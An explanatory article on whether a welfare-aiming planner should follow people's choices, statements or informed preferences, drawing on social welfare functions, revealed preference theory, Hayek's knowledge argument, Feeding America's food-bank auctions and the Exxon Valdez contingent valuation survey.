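# Should a planner that aims at welfare follow what people choose and what they say they want?

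## What a welfare planner is and how it learns what people want

In welfare economics, the study of which policies and arrangements leave people better off, the social planner is an imaginary decision-maker who controls everything relevant to a problem, such as how much each person consumes and how long each person works. Economists ask which of the feasible allocations the planner should choose. Friedrich Hayek argued that no central body could gather the scattered knowledge such a planner would need. Economists still use the device because it requires them to define what makes one allocation better than another.

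A welfare planner, broadly defined, is any body or system that allocates resources or sets rules for many people to make their lives go better. It can learn what people want from what they choose and what they say, but the two often conflict.

### The social welfare function

A social welfare function is the usual way to define "better". Abram Bergson proposed it in 1938 and Paul Samuelson developed it in 1947. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, reread both economists' texts to settle what they meant. In its most general form, the function is any rule E that assigns a number to each allocation x, with higher numbers for better allocations. The rule need not depend on anyone's preferences, so a ruler could use one that ranks allocations by how many cathedrals they leave room for.

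Preferences enter through a further condition, which Samuelson called "individualism". If everyone is indifferent between two allocations, both must get the same number. If a change moves somebody to a position that she ranks higher, and nobody else drops to one he ranks lower, the number must rise. Given that condition, and the standard assumption that each person cares only about her own share, the function takes this form:

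E(x) = W(u1(x1), ..., un(xn))

Here x1 is what person 1 receives, and u1 is an index that rises whenever she receives something she ranks higher. W combines the n indices into one number, which rises when any one index rises and the others stay the same.

People's preferences are supposed to determine the u's, which stand for each person's utility. They do not settle W, the function that combines those utilities into social welfare, because how much a gain for one person should count against a loss for another is an ethical judgement. Bergson and Samuelson left that judgement open, and Samuelson wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible". Fleurbaey and Mongin defend the logic of the function but concede that leaving the judgement open made it useless for policy decisions.

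Later writers have proposed specific forms for W, and the legal scholar Matthew Adler sets out the main ones in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* (2024). Suppose policy A leaves two people with well-being of 10 and 2, and policy B leaves them with 6 and 5. A utilitarian function adds the numbers, so A ranks higher, by 12 to 11. A prioritarian function gives extra weight to the worse off by putting each number through a curve that flattens as it rises before adding them. With square roots, A scores about 4.58 and B about 4.69, so B ranks higher.

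That arithmetic assumes that a 5 for one person means the same as a 5 for another, and Adler says his framework fails without such comparisons. Bergson and Samuelson thought the u's needed to record only each person's own order of preference, and Fleurbaey and Mongin show that this can work. A planner can take a standard basket of goods, find the fraction of it that each person would consider as good as what she has now, and judge the allocation by the lowest fraction, without comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. This matters in practice because a planner that watches a household choose one box over another learns which box the household prefers, but not whether the household gains more than the family next door.

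### Planners that exist

Government agencies that use cost-benefit analysis come closest to the textbook planner. US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993 (Robinson 2025, *Guidance Is Not Enough*). The standard method values a policy in money, by adding up what the people who gain would pay to have it and subtracting what the people who lose would accept as compensation. In The Regulatory Review's *Beyond Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2012), Adler objected that the total is insensitive to distribution. One rich household that would pay $100 for a new road outweighs nine poor ones that would each want $10 to put up with it. In a later essay for The Regulatory Review, Adler treated the method as a stand-in for a social welfare function. It is a reasonable stand-in for the utilitarian function when winners and losers have similar incomes and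 circumstances, and in other cases analysts can correct it by weighting the amounts.

British officials appraise proposals using HM Treasury's manual, *The Green Book 2026* (2026). It is based on the principles of welfare economics and counts all the benefits, costs and risks that affect the well-being of UK residents.

Other bodies and systems do similar work without being called welfare planners. A public employment service that matches jobseekers to vacancies can go by the jobs people apply for or by what they tell a caseworker. A ranking algorithm orders posts or videos for millions of people, often based on what they clicked before. An AI assistant learns what a user wants mostly from what the user tells it. None of these writes out a W, and they count as welfare planners only to the extent that the people who run them aim at users' welfare. An operator that ranks videos to sell advertising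 is not a welfare planner, even if it uses the same software.

### Revealed, stated and informed preferences

A revealed preference is a ranking that the planner infers from choices. On the simplest definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if she ever picks X when Y is also available. A shopper who takes white bread when wholemeal is beside it at the same price reveals that she ranks white bread at least as high as wholemeal.

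Inferring what people want from their choices requires those choices to be consistent. Economists test for this with the weak axiom of revealed preference: someone who picks X when Y is available should not pick Y on another occasion when both are available. Sensible people break this rule. The encyclopedia's example is a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had also been an orange. A planner that concluded from the refusal that the guest dislikes apples would be wrong.

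A stated preference is a ranking or valuation that a person gives in words, such as in a survey, a vote or an instruction. A commuter states a preference when she writes on a council questionnaire that she would rather have a bus lane than more parking. A planner can treat her answer as behaviour, like a purchase, or as a report from the only person with direct access to her mind. Stated preferences also cover more than choices do, because people can rank options that nobody can offer them.

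Governments use both revealed and stated preference to value goods that have no market price. An HM Treasury discussion paper on valuing things like health, family stability and the environment covers both methods alongside a newer one, which starts from measurements of people's subjective well-being. HM Treasury includes all three in the 2026 manual, so one ministry could have three different figures for the value of the same park.

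An informed preference is what a person would want with the relevant information, clear reasoning and time to reflect. Someone with a cold who asks the doctor for antibiotics would usually stop wanting them after learning that they don't work against viruses, so the informed preference is to go without. Economists sometimes call such preferences latent, because they think of them as lying beneath people's mistakes. According to the encyclopedia's entry, there is no easy way to work out a person's ideally considered preferences from her actual preferences and circumstances. A planner can sometimes get close by explaining the facts, waiting, and asking again.

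### What counts as welfare

Which of these a planner should use depends partly on what welfare is. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry does. Preference-satisfaction theories (the entry calls them desire theories) hold that a person's life goes better the more she gets what she wants. Hedonists think welfare depends only on the balance of pleasure over pain. Objective-list theories hold that certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, improve a life for reasons beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy.

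Economists mostly work with preference theories of welfare, and the reason was in large part practical. Choices can be observed, while pleasure and pain are hard to measure and even harder to compare between people. But the social welfare function does not require preferences. Adler's version also works with happiness scores or measures of objective goods, as long as the numbers are comparable across people. A planner that uses preferences for the u's therefore either assumes a preference theory of welfare or has some other reason for using them.

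### Evidence and authority

There are two reasons for a planner to follow people's preferences, and much of the dispute depends on distinguishing them. A preference can be evidence of what is good for a person, because people tend to know a good deal about their own lives. A preference can also have authority, meaning that the person is entitled to decide and the planner should follow her decision even if it is a bad one.

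Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, defend using preferences as evidence of welfare. They deny that welfare is preference satisfaction, since people want some things for other people's sake, and false beliefs lead them to want things that are worse for them. But they hold that preferences reliably indicate welfare when people are looking after their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them, and they think welfare economics needs nothing more. In Hausman's later version, as Fanciullo describes it in *On Sense and Preference*, preferences are evidence of a person's welfare when she knows enough about the options, judges them well, and chooses for her own benefit.

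One of Hausman's examples shows how easily a choice can fail the last condition. Jill would like wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband she would stay sober, so her choice is poor evidence that water is better for her. Hausman concludes in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* (2012) that there is little reason to satisfy preferences where they are not good evidence of welfare.

In *The behavioural economist and the social planner* (2013), the economist Robert Sugden says that conventional welfare economics addresses a planner imagined as a benevolent despot. He would rather address the people concerned and recommend only what it is in each person's interest to agree to. Thoma (2020), in *Wellbeing and Human Development*, explains why this approach relies on people's own view of their interests. If rules and institutions must be justifiable to every citizen, each citizen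 has to be able to see that a policy serves her, and she can see that only if the argument appeals to her interests as she understands them. She is owed this justification even if she is mistaken about what is good for her.

A person's choice can be good evidence about their welfare even when they have no right to decide, and poor evidence when they do. A five-year-old who keeps reaching for a blanket gives excellent evidence that she is cold, but few parents would conclude that she is entitled to set the thermostat. An adult who smokes may be giving poor evidence about what is good for him, but many people would still say that the decision is his. New research on smoking can weaken that evidence without weakening his right to decide.

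Preference-satisfaction theories fit a little awkwardly into this division. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes these theories, on which satisfying a preference constitutes the benefit, from Hausman and McPherson's view, on which it is only a sign of one. But a planner that accepts such a theory can observe only purchases, survey answers and votes, so it still has to ask how well these track what the person wants.

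### The food boxes

Suppose a city gives a weekly food box to each of 1,000 households and can fill it with either vegetables or ready meals. When the city asks, 700 households say they want vegetables and 300 say ready meals. When it then lets them choose either box for free, 400 take vegetables and 600 take ready meals. The city gives everyone the facts about nutrition and cooking time, and a few weeks to think. On reflection, 200 of the 600 wish they had taken vegetables and none of the 400 regrets the choice, so 600 households now have an informed preference for vegetables. By a well-being measure, 800 households would do better with vegetables.

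| What the city goes by | Vegetable boxes | Ready-meal boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 400 | 600 |
| Informed preferences | 600 | 400 |
| Statements | 700 | 300 |
| Well-being measure | 800 | 200 |

Each of the four counts would lead the city to place a different order with the supplier. If the supplier would deliver only one kind of box and the city went by simple majority, it would order ready meals based on people's choices and vegetables based on any of the other three counts.

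Only 400 households took vegetables, so at least 300 of the 700 that asked for vegetables must have taken ready meals with both boxes in front of them. At least 200 households still want ready meals after reflection, even though they do better with vegetables according to the measure. If the city treats preferences as evidence, it has to decide whether to trust the measure or those households. A city that thinks households are entitled to decide will let them have the ready meals, and would do so even if the measure showed all 1,000 households doing better with vegetables.

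The table also doesn't show how much anyone gains or loses. Perhaps the 800 would be slightly healthier on vegetables, while the other 200 have no working stove and would go hungry if they were given vegetables. If everyone had to get the same box, a W that favours the worse off could then rank ready meals higher, even though the 800 are the majority.

The example assumes fixed preferences, but people's preferences change over time. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences lists habit, imitation and what producers supply among the causes of change that researchers have modelled. After a year of vegetable boxes, some of the 600 might have learned to cook the vegetables and come to like them. The next count of choices would then partly reflect the city's earlier order.

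The city in the example also answers to nobody, whereas real planners answer to politicians. Adler points out that the legal authority to select a social welfare function, or to use cost-benefit analysis instead, lies with officials and institutions such as an elected president or a legislature. Officials do use this authority. In 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the President's office, replaced its 2003 guidance on regulatory analysis, Circular A-4, with a new version. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the office rescinded the new version and reinstated the old one in February 2025. The official method for counting costs and benefits therefore changed twice, and neither change required a change in what the public wanted. A mayor facing an election could go further and steer the food boxes towards a friendly supplier or a loyal district,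 which is diversion, the use of a welfare planner for ends other than welfare.

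## The case for following what people choose

Consumer sovereignty is the principle that people's choices should determine what an economy produces and who gets it. A planner that accepts this principle relies mainly on revealed preferences. In the food-box example, the planner would let each household take whichever box it likes and order boxes to match those choices, whatever the households had said in the survey.

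Defenders of the principle point out that people have to give something up to fake a choice. A household can tick "vegetables" on a questionnaire to please the council and lose nothing, but if it takes the vegetables, it gives up the ready meals. People also know their own circumstances. An official is unlikely to know that the oven is broken or that the youngest child won't eat peas, but the household takes both into account when it picks a box. Finally, the planner doesn't need a theory of the good to decide how an hour saved on cooking compares with an extra portion of greens, because each household makes that trade-off for itself.

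### What purchases reveal

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a way to infer a shopper's ranking of baskets of goods from her purchases, without assuming anything about what goes on in her mind. He needed only a consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference applied to someone who faces prices. If she buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she should buy B only when she can't afford A.

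Suppose A holds four loaves and two bags of apples, and B holds two loaves and five bags of apples.

| | Price of a loaf | Price of a bag of apples | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £2 | £1 | £10 | £9 | A |
| Week 2 | £3 | £1 | £14 | £11 | B |
| Week 3 | £1 | £2 | £8 | £12 | B |

In week 1 she spends £10 on A when she could have had B for £9, which reveals that she ranks A higher. In week 2 she has £11 and buys B, which is consistent because she could not have afforded A. In week 3 she has £12 and buys B although A would have cost only £8, which breaks the condition. Her tastes may have changed, or she may have had guests who like apples. Either way, her purchases no longer give the planner a single ranking of the two baskets.

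A common objection, which Week 2 bears on, is that choices reflect income as well as want. A poor family that buys the cheapest cut of meat may not like it best. Samuelson's condition allows for this, because a purchase shows a preference only over other baskets the shopper could have afforded. The objection is stronger when a planner compares different people. A rich household can outbid a poor one for a box that it wants less, and the condition doesn't correct for that. To do so, the planner would have to control how much each household has to spend.

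### Why a person's own preferences should decide

Even if a planner can infer from people's purchases how they rank their options, it still needs a reason to act on that ranking. The economist John Harsanyi offered one, which he called preference autonomy, in his essay *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. He wrote that in judging what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

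Harsanyi argued for following what people choose partly by rejecting the alternatives. He objected to hedonism because people often care more about what happens in the world than about their own feelings. For example, someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend. The philosopher G. E. Moore would have judged lives by mental states of intrinsic worth, such as those involved in friendship or the appreciation of art. Harsanyi replied that people plainly want other things too, and he did not see how anyone could prove that they shouldn't.

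Harsanyi agreed that people sometimes want what is bad for them, but he thought this could only mean that what they are now pursuing conflicts with their own deeper preferences. Anyone who believes in objective goods will reject this, and say that a contented recluse misses something by having no friends, even if no amount of reflection would make him want any. Harsanyi also did not want planners to follow every choice, since he excluded mistaken and antisocial preferences.

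### When choices conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) think choices can guide a planner simply because they are choices, whether or not they express an underlying preference. Under their rule, option x is better for a person than option y only if she never chooses y when x is available. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y when both are available, the planner ranks neither above the other.

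Suppose the city adds a soup box. Offered two boxes at a time, a household takes vegetables over soup, soup over ready meals, and ready meals over vegetables, so its choices form a cycle. Offered all three, it takes vegetables. It has never taken soup when vegetables were available, so vegetables rank above soup. It has never taken ready meals when soup was available, so soup ranks above ready meals. But it has taken each of vegetables and ready meals when the other was available, so the rule leaves those two unranked. The city therefore knows not to send soup if it has vegetables.

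The rule also covers choices that depend on how the options are presented. Bernheim and Rangel separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, such as the order of a list, the default, or the time of choosing. They count a feature as part of an option if it would stay the same were the planner to choose instead. A car's colour is therefore part of the option, while the day on which a person chooses it is an ancillary condition. If a household takes whichever box comes first on the form, the city can't learn from that choice which box is better for the household.

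The ranking provably has no cycles (such as A above B, B above C, and C above A), provided that the planner knows what the person would choose from every finite set of options. It also provably counts whatever the person would choose from a set as one of the best options in that set, so it never overrules a choice. Any other rule with this property leaves at least as many pairs of options unranked.

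But the rule can leave many options unranked. In an example that Bernheim and Rangel base loosely on an experiment, a shopper picks strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Under the rule, either strawberry jam or nothing could be best for him when all thirty are available. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if people reverse themselves often enough, a planner can conclude very little. If reversals are rare, the planner will reach almost the same conclusions as a conventional economist who ignored them.

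### Choices that rest on false beliefs

People can also choose consistently and still be wrong about what they are choosing. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and wants medicine B because he mistakenly thinks it is the best treatment. Medicine A would cure him and B would do almost nothing, but a planner that followed his choice would give him B.

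Bernheim and Rangel would disregard a choice made by someone who misunderstands her options. She is in effect choosing from a different set, so her choice doesn't show which of the real options she prefers. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, and get hurt because the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors want to be hit, so the planner should go by what they do when they notice the cars.

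To identify such cases, the planner needs evidence other than choices. It might test what the person knew, ask her whether she misunderstood, or draw on research about how the brain handles information. Bernheim and Rangel would use this evidence only to decide which choices count, not to replace them. They accept that people with dementia and young children may make few sound choices. A planner could then use the choices of similar people whose judgement is intact.

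This seems right in Ron's case, where a doctor can easily explain the facts and ask him again. It is harder to apply when a false belief affects everything a person chooses. Someone who is convinced that all doctors are poisoners will never make a choice about medicine that the planner could count. Each exclusion also gives the planner some discretion over whose choices matter, which many defenders of consumer sovereignty hoped to avoid. Correcting the person's false beliefs and letting her choose again can limit this discretion, because the planner then doesn't have to guess what she would have wanted.

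### Knowledge the planner does not have

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could get the information. He granted that a planner with a full account of everyone's preferences and of all the available means could find the best allocation by logic alone. But he argued that this knowledge is scattered among individuals in often contradictory pieces, and that it concerns "ends whose relative importance only these individuals know".

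Hayek granted that experts might be the best holders of scientific knowledge, but he was more interested in knowledge of particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, and statistics leave it out because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality or location. He therefore concluded that the person on the spot should decide.

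That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices could supply that information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere economise. They don't need to know about the mine, or even whether tin has become scarcer because supply has fallen or because someone has found a new use for it.

Some local knowledge is tacit, which means people who have it cannot easily put it into words. Hayek's essay does not use the term, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, include it in their account of his argument. Many wants are tacit too. A cook may be unable to state the value of cereal in terms of pasta, yet know at once whether to accept a swap. If she makes the swap, she uses what she knows without having to explain it. Hayek's argument therefore counts against relying on surveys as well as experts.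 It does not show that people use their knowledge well, since a smoker can know his circumstances perfectly and still choose badly.

### What AI could change

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig ask whether Hayek's conclusion holds if AI can collect and process local knowledge. They use the property-rights theory of the firm, which starts from the fact that no contract can cover everything. Whoever owns an asset decides what the contract leaves open, and keeps the asset if the deal breaks down. Ownership therefore affects how much effort people put in.

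One example is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. The parties first settle who owns the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as a manager learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could have joined.

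Let v be the value of a little more effort by a manager who works with headquarters and has only her own café to work with. The number λ (lambda) is how many times more valuable that effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. The number α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the share of v that she could get without headquarters. If headquarters owns the cafés, the part of her incentive that depends on ownership is λv/6. If the managers own them, it is v/6 + αv/2, where the last term comes from what she could earn on her own. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when

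λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so central ownership produces more whenever this condition holds. If a manager could get half the value alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. Central ownership can also produce more below that threshold if headquarters' effort matters enough.

The model then adds the assumption that a café is worthless without its manager's local knowledge, which she cannot pass on. If headquarters owns both cafés but has the cooperation of only one manager, the other café adds nothing. Putting both cafés under one owner therefore brings no gain to offset the manager's loss of her fallback. Local ownership produces more however large λ is, which is Hayek's conclusion in the model's terms.

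AI changes the result by making the knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig contrast a shopkeeper who remembers that a customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream with Walmart's head office, which can learn such preferences from till records. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

Headquarters must also be able to use what it knows. Suppose there are N identical managers and headquarters can process information about only K of their cafés. The condition for central ownership becomes

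λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed about 12 if headquarters can handle ten cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all of them. Better AI raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can handle, and so lowers the λ required.

Several conditions would still favour decentralisation. Some knowledge, particularly of rare cases, may be hard to write down, and predictive models work less well when people's preferences are highly idiosyncratic. Signals take time to travel, so a local decision-maker could react faster even if every decision-maker were an AI system. Competition and privacy law can prevent one owner from pooling the data. People may also want a human to make certain decisions, such as sentencing. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

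They find early support in retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The combined market share of the four largest US retailers rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These trends fit the model, but they began long before modern AI and could have other causes.

Even if the model is right, it weakens the case for consumer sovereignty less than it weakens Hayek's case for leaving production decisions to the person on the spot. The model concerns who controls the cafés and doesn't include customers. Walmart moved stocking decisions from its shops to head office by tracking what customers bought. A central planner could likewise take over production and still learn from people's choices what they want. It could do without those choices only if it predicted them so well that nobody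 needed to make them.

AI could also make purchases worse evidence of what people want. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider AI agents that shop for people and sometimes misread what they want. If each buyer is a small part of a large market, and the errors are independent and average out to zero, prices will still reflect what people want. If many agents share a bias towards the same marketplace, or if an outsider can manipulate them, prices may instead reflect the agents' errors, and the planner would then be following those errors.

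The debate about planning has since spread beyond economics journals. Martin Sandbu wrote about it in the Financial Times in 2026, and critics replied to him.

### How Feeding America learned from bids

Feeding America, a US charity, divides donated food among more than 200 regional food banks, most of which pass it on to local pantries and soup kitchens. In 2005 it stopped assigning the food centrally and let the food banks bid for it. The economist Canice Prendergast helped design the change and describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

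Under Feeding America's old system, food banks waited in a queue. Each food bank's position depended on how much food it had received relative to its Goal Factor, a measure of need that was roughly the number of poor people in its area. When a truckload became available, the food bank at the front had four to six hours to accept it. The system met its own target almost exactly, since a food bank with a 1% higher Goal Factor received about 1% more food. But it treated every pound of food as equal. Feeding America also knew little about the food that food banks got from other sources, which made up about three-quarters of their supplies, and it once offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank when that food bank already had a warehouse full of them.

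Under the old system, refusing a load did not help a food bank much, because it lost its place in the queue just as if it had accepted. Altmann estimates in *Choice by Design* that food banks were about three times as willing to accept any given load under that system as under the new one. An acceptance was therefore poor evidence that a food bank wanted the food. A planner that learns from choices has to check what people would have lost by choosing differently.

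The new system gave each food bank a budget of "shares" that it could spend only on food and other goods in the auctions. Food banks submitted sealed bids twice a day, and the highest bidder for each truckload paid what it had bid. At midnight Feeding America returned the day's spent shares to all the food banks in proportion to their Goal Factors. Small food banks could borrow shares without interest or join with others to split a truckload. Food banks could also bid as low as minus 2,000 shares, which let them earn shares by taking food that nobody wanted.

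This design answers the objection about income. An auction in dollars would have favoured food banks with rich donors, which is why Feeding America had avoided one. With shares, a food bank that served twice as many poor people had about twice as much to spend, however good it was at raising money. Food banks also had a reason not to exaggerate how much they wanted something, since shares spent on pasta could not go on cereal. Their bids were still not a perfect measure of what they wanted, because a bidder that pays its own bid has a reason to offer less than the food is worth to it. Prendergast had argued for charging the winner the second-highest bid, which reduces that incentive, but the design group preferred the simpler rule.

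Feeding America learned new things from the bids. Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Produce was cheap because food banks already had so much of it that more was worth almost nothing to them, not because they disliked it. Food banks that were well supplied from elsewhere bought small amounts of expensive food and left some of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for the rest. The food banks that Prendergast classes as food-poor got 66% more of the cheaper foods than before, and 10% more of the expensive ones. John Arnold, a food bank director who had told Prendergast "I don't believe in markets", became one of the system's most enthusiastic users.

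Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Food banks also saved $16 million a year by collecting from closer donors, and donations rose by more than 100 million pounds. Altmann simulated both systems using bids from 2014 to 2017 and estimates that the gain was equivalent to 32.7% more food, with about 88% of food banks better off. An earlier draft by Altmann estimated 17.1%, so the size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. Nearly half of the gain came from offering the day's loads together, so that food banks could compare them. Another 36% came from letting food banks show how badly they wanted each load. More than 200 food banks were still in the network in December 2025, bidding for items such as formula, according to KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions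 to distribute donations to food banks* (2025).

The Feeding America case is good evidence for Hayek's claim about knowledge. Prendergast thinks that, given what Feeding America knew under the old system, offering everyone the same food was close to the best it could do. The case is weaker evidence that people's choices track their own welfare, because the bidders were food bank staff, not the people who ate the food. Altmann infers the food banks' needs from their bids, so his estimate cannot show whether those bids were wise. Prendergast's finding that small food banks gained food "at little nutritional cost" is a partial check that does not rely on the bids.

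The setting was also unusually favourable. More than a million pounds of food arrived every day, so a food bank that lost an auction could wait for the next one, and the same food banks took part year after year. A planner allocating something scarce and urgent, such as hospital beds in an epidemic, could not count on frequent new supply or repeat participants.

### What the city would order

A city that follows choices would order 400 vegetable boxes and 600 boxes of ready meals, whatever the survey or the well-being measure showed. It is less clear what the city should do about the 200 households that regret taking ready meals. Their regret is a statement rather than a choice, so on a strict view the city should wait to see what they take next time. If they switch to vegetables now that they know the facts, Bernheim and Rangel's approach would let the city discard their first choice as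 a misunderstanding, and the order would become 600 vegetable boxes and 400 of ready meals. If they take ready meals again, the city would keep sending them.

Both boxes are free, so a rich household cannot outbid a poor one. Poverty can still affect the choice, since a family without a working stove will take ready meals no matter how much it likes vegetables. The city would be right to send that family ready meals this week, but it should not conclude that the family would turn down a stove.

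The free choice also doesn't show how much each household cares. The city could copy Feeding America's approach and give every household 100 points a month to bid for boxes. A household that badly wanted vegetables could spend most of its points on them, and one that cared little could save its points for a week when it cared more.

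## The case for following what people say they want

Some of the things people care about never show up in what they buy. If a species of whale dies out, millions of people may be sorry, including many who never planned to see one, but they will keep buying the same things. A city resident can't buy cleaner air for herself alone. Someone may care a good deal about children dying of malaria abroad without ever facing a price for saving them. Donations are only weak evidence of how much people care, because one person's gift rarely decides whether the whales survive, and each person can leave the giving to others. A planner that looks only at choices will value such things far too low, so it also has to ask people how much they care about them.

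Asking can also help where people do choose. A man who opens a betting app every evening may be acting from habit, or giving in to temptation and regretting it each time. His spending suggests that he values the app, but if the planner asks him, he may say he wishes he had never installed it.

### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of this kind of conflict in 1971. He distinguished first-order desires to do or have something, such as a cigarette, from second-order desires about one's own desires, such as wanting to stop wanting cigarettes. Frankfurt was most interested in people who want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act.

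His example is an addict who hates his addiction. This man wants the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to win. When he takes the drug, his choice shows which desire was stronger, but he sides with the other one. A second addict is glad to be an addict. Both men buy the drug, so a planner that only watches purchases can't tell them apart, but one that asked them might. Some researchers have applied the same idea to social media by ranking feeds according to what users say they want.

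Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call these desires meta-preferences and give the example of people who have racist instincts and wish they didn't. They add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. Some people also feel that emotional moments reveal their true preferences better than reflection does. Someone who says she wants to like opera may only be giving the respectable answer.

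### Putting a price on an oil spill

Contingent valuation is a survey method for turning statements into amounts of money. The survey describes a change and asks what people would pay for it, and their answers are contingent on that description. The best-known example followed the March 1989 grounding of the tanker Exxon Valdez, which spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. One estimate put the lost recreation at only about $4 million. The State of Alaska, which was preparing to sue Exxon, paid for a survey to find out what the spill had cost Americans who might never visit the Sound. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe the survey in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*.

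The scenario came first and took 18 months and four pilot surveys to develop. Interviewers visited a random sample of households across the country and spent almost half of a 40-minute interview explaining the spill. They said it had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that no species was in danger, and that bird numbers should recover within three to five years. They showed maps and photographs but no pictures of oiled birds, which might have raised people's answers. Then they described a programme to prevent another such spill over the next ten years, in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound.

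The researchers then had to choose a payment vehicle, the means by which people would pay. They considered higher oil prices, but Iraq had just invaded Kuwait and petrol prices were unstable, so they settled on a one-off federal tax on each household, alongside a tax on the oil companies.

The interviewer then asked how the respondent would vote if the programme cost the household a stated amount. The researchers randomly assigned each household one of four amounts. Support was 67% at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. The interviewer then asked everyone again, with a higher amount after a yes and a lower amount after a no. If a household accepted $30 and refused $60, the most it would pay is between those amounts.

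The researchers used these pairs of answers to estimate how many households fell into each range. They then assigned every household the lowest value in its range to get the lowest mean that fits the answers.

| Most the household would pay | Share of households | Share × bottom of range |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $5 | 28.6% | $0.00 |
| $5 to $10 | 2.9% | $0.15 |
| $10 to $30 | 15.0% | $1.50 |
| $30 to $60 | 15.7% | $4.71 |
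| $60 to $120 | 15.7% | $9.42 |
| $120 to $250 | 13.2% | $15.84 |
| Over $250 | 8.8% | $22.00 |

The last column adds up to a mean of about $54. Roughly two-fifths of that comes from the 9% of households in the top range, so the mean depends heavily on a small group. It also depends on the statistical method. When the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the same answers, the mean was $97, or $79 if the curve allowed for people who would pay nothing. They used the median, about $30, for their headline figure because a few large answers can't move it much. Multiplying the median by the number of English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion. The $54 mean would have given $4.87 billion.

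Exxon settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion, and spent more than $2 billion on response and restoration. The Coast Guard later set up a programme much like the one in the survey. When a tanker's steering failed after it left Valdez, its escort was able to push it clear when it was about 100 feet from the rocks.

The answers were at least stable. Another organisation repeated the survey nationally two years later and got almost identical estimates. But some answers are harder to interpret. About 18% of respondents volunteered that Exxon or the oil companies should pay, and Carson and colleagues found that these people were willing to pay much less than similar people who did not protest. Someone who votes no because he thinks Exxon should pay may still value the Sound highly. Correcting for such protests raises the median willingness to pay from $30 to $37.

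### The conditions of the NOAA panel

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the US rules for assessing damage from oil spills, asked six experts whether such surveys could be reliable. The panel, led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, set demanding conditions in its *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993). Researchers should draw a random sample, preferably interview people face to face, and describe the programme accurately. They should ask what people would pay, not what compensation they would demand, and put the question as a vote. They should remind respondents that the money would come out of their other spending and, just before the vote, remind them of similar places that the spill had left unharmed. Respondents should be free not to answer, and those who vote should explain their choice. When unsure between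 designs, researchers should choose the one likely to give the lower figure.

The panel thought a survey that met these conditions would produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". The Exxon Valdez survey already met most of them, though the panel thought it had not properly tested whether respondents believed what they were told about the Sound's recovery.

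### Why people misstate what they want

The panel wanted a vote because people have a reason to answer open questions strategically. Suppose a park would cost £90, and three residents would each pay £30 in tax if the city built it. The park is worth £50 to Ann, £20 to Ben and £10 to Cara. The total is £80, which is less than the cost, so the park isn't worth building.

The city doesn't know these values, so it asks the residents and will build the park if their answers add up to at least £90. If everyone tells the truth, the city doesn't build it. But if Ann says £70, the total is £100 and the city does. She pays £30 for something worth £50 to her, while Ben and Cara pay £60 between them for something worth £30 to them. If Ben expects this, he can say £0, which brings the total back to £80. The city then makes the right decision, but only by luck, because two of the answers are false. If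 the city instead taxed each resident whatever she said the park was worth, people would have a reason to understate its value, in the hope that others would pay.

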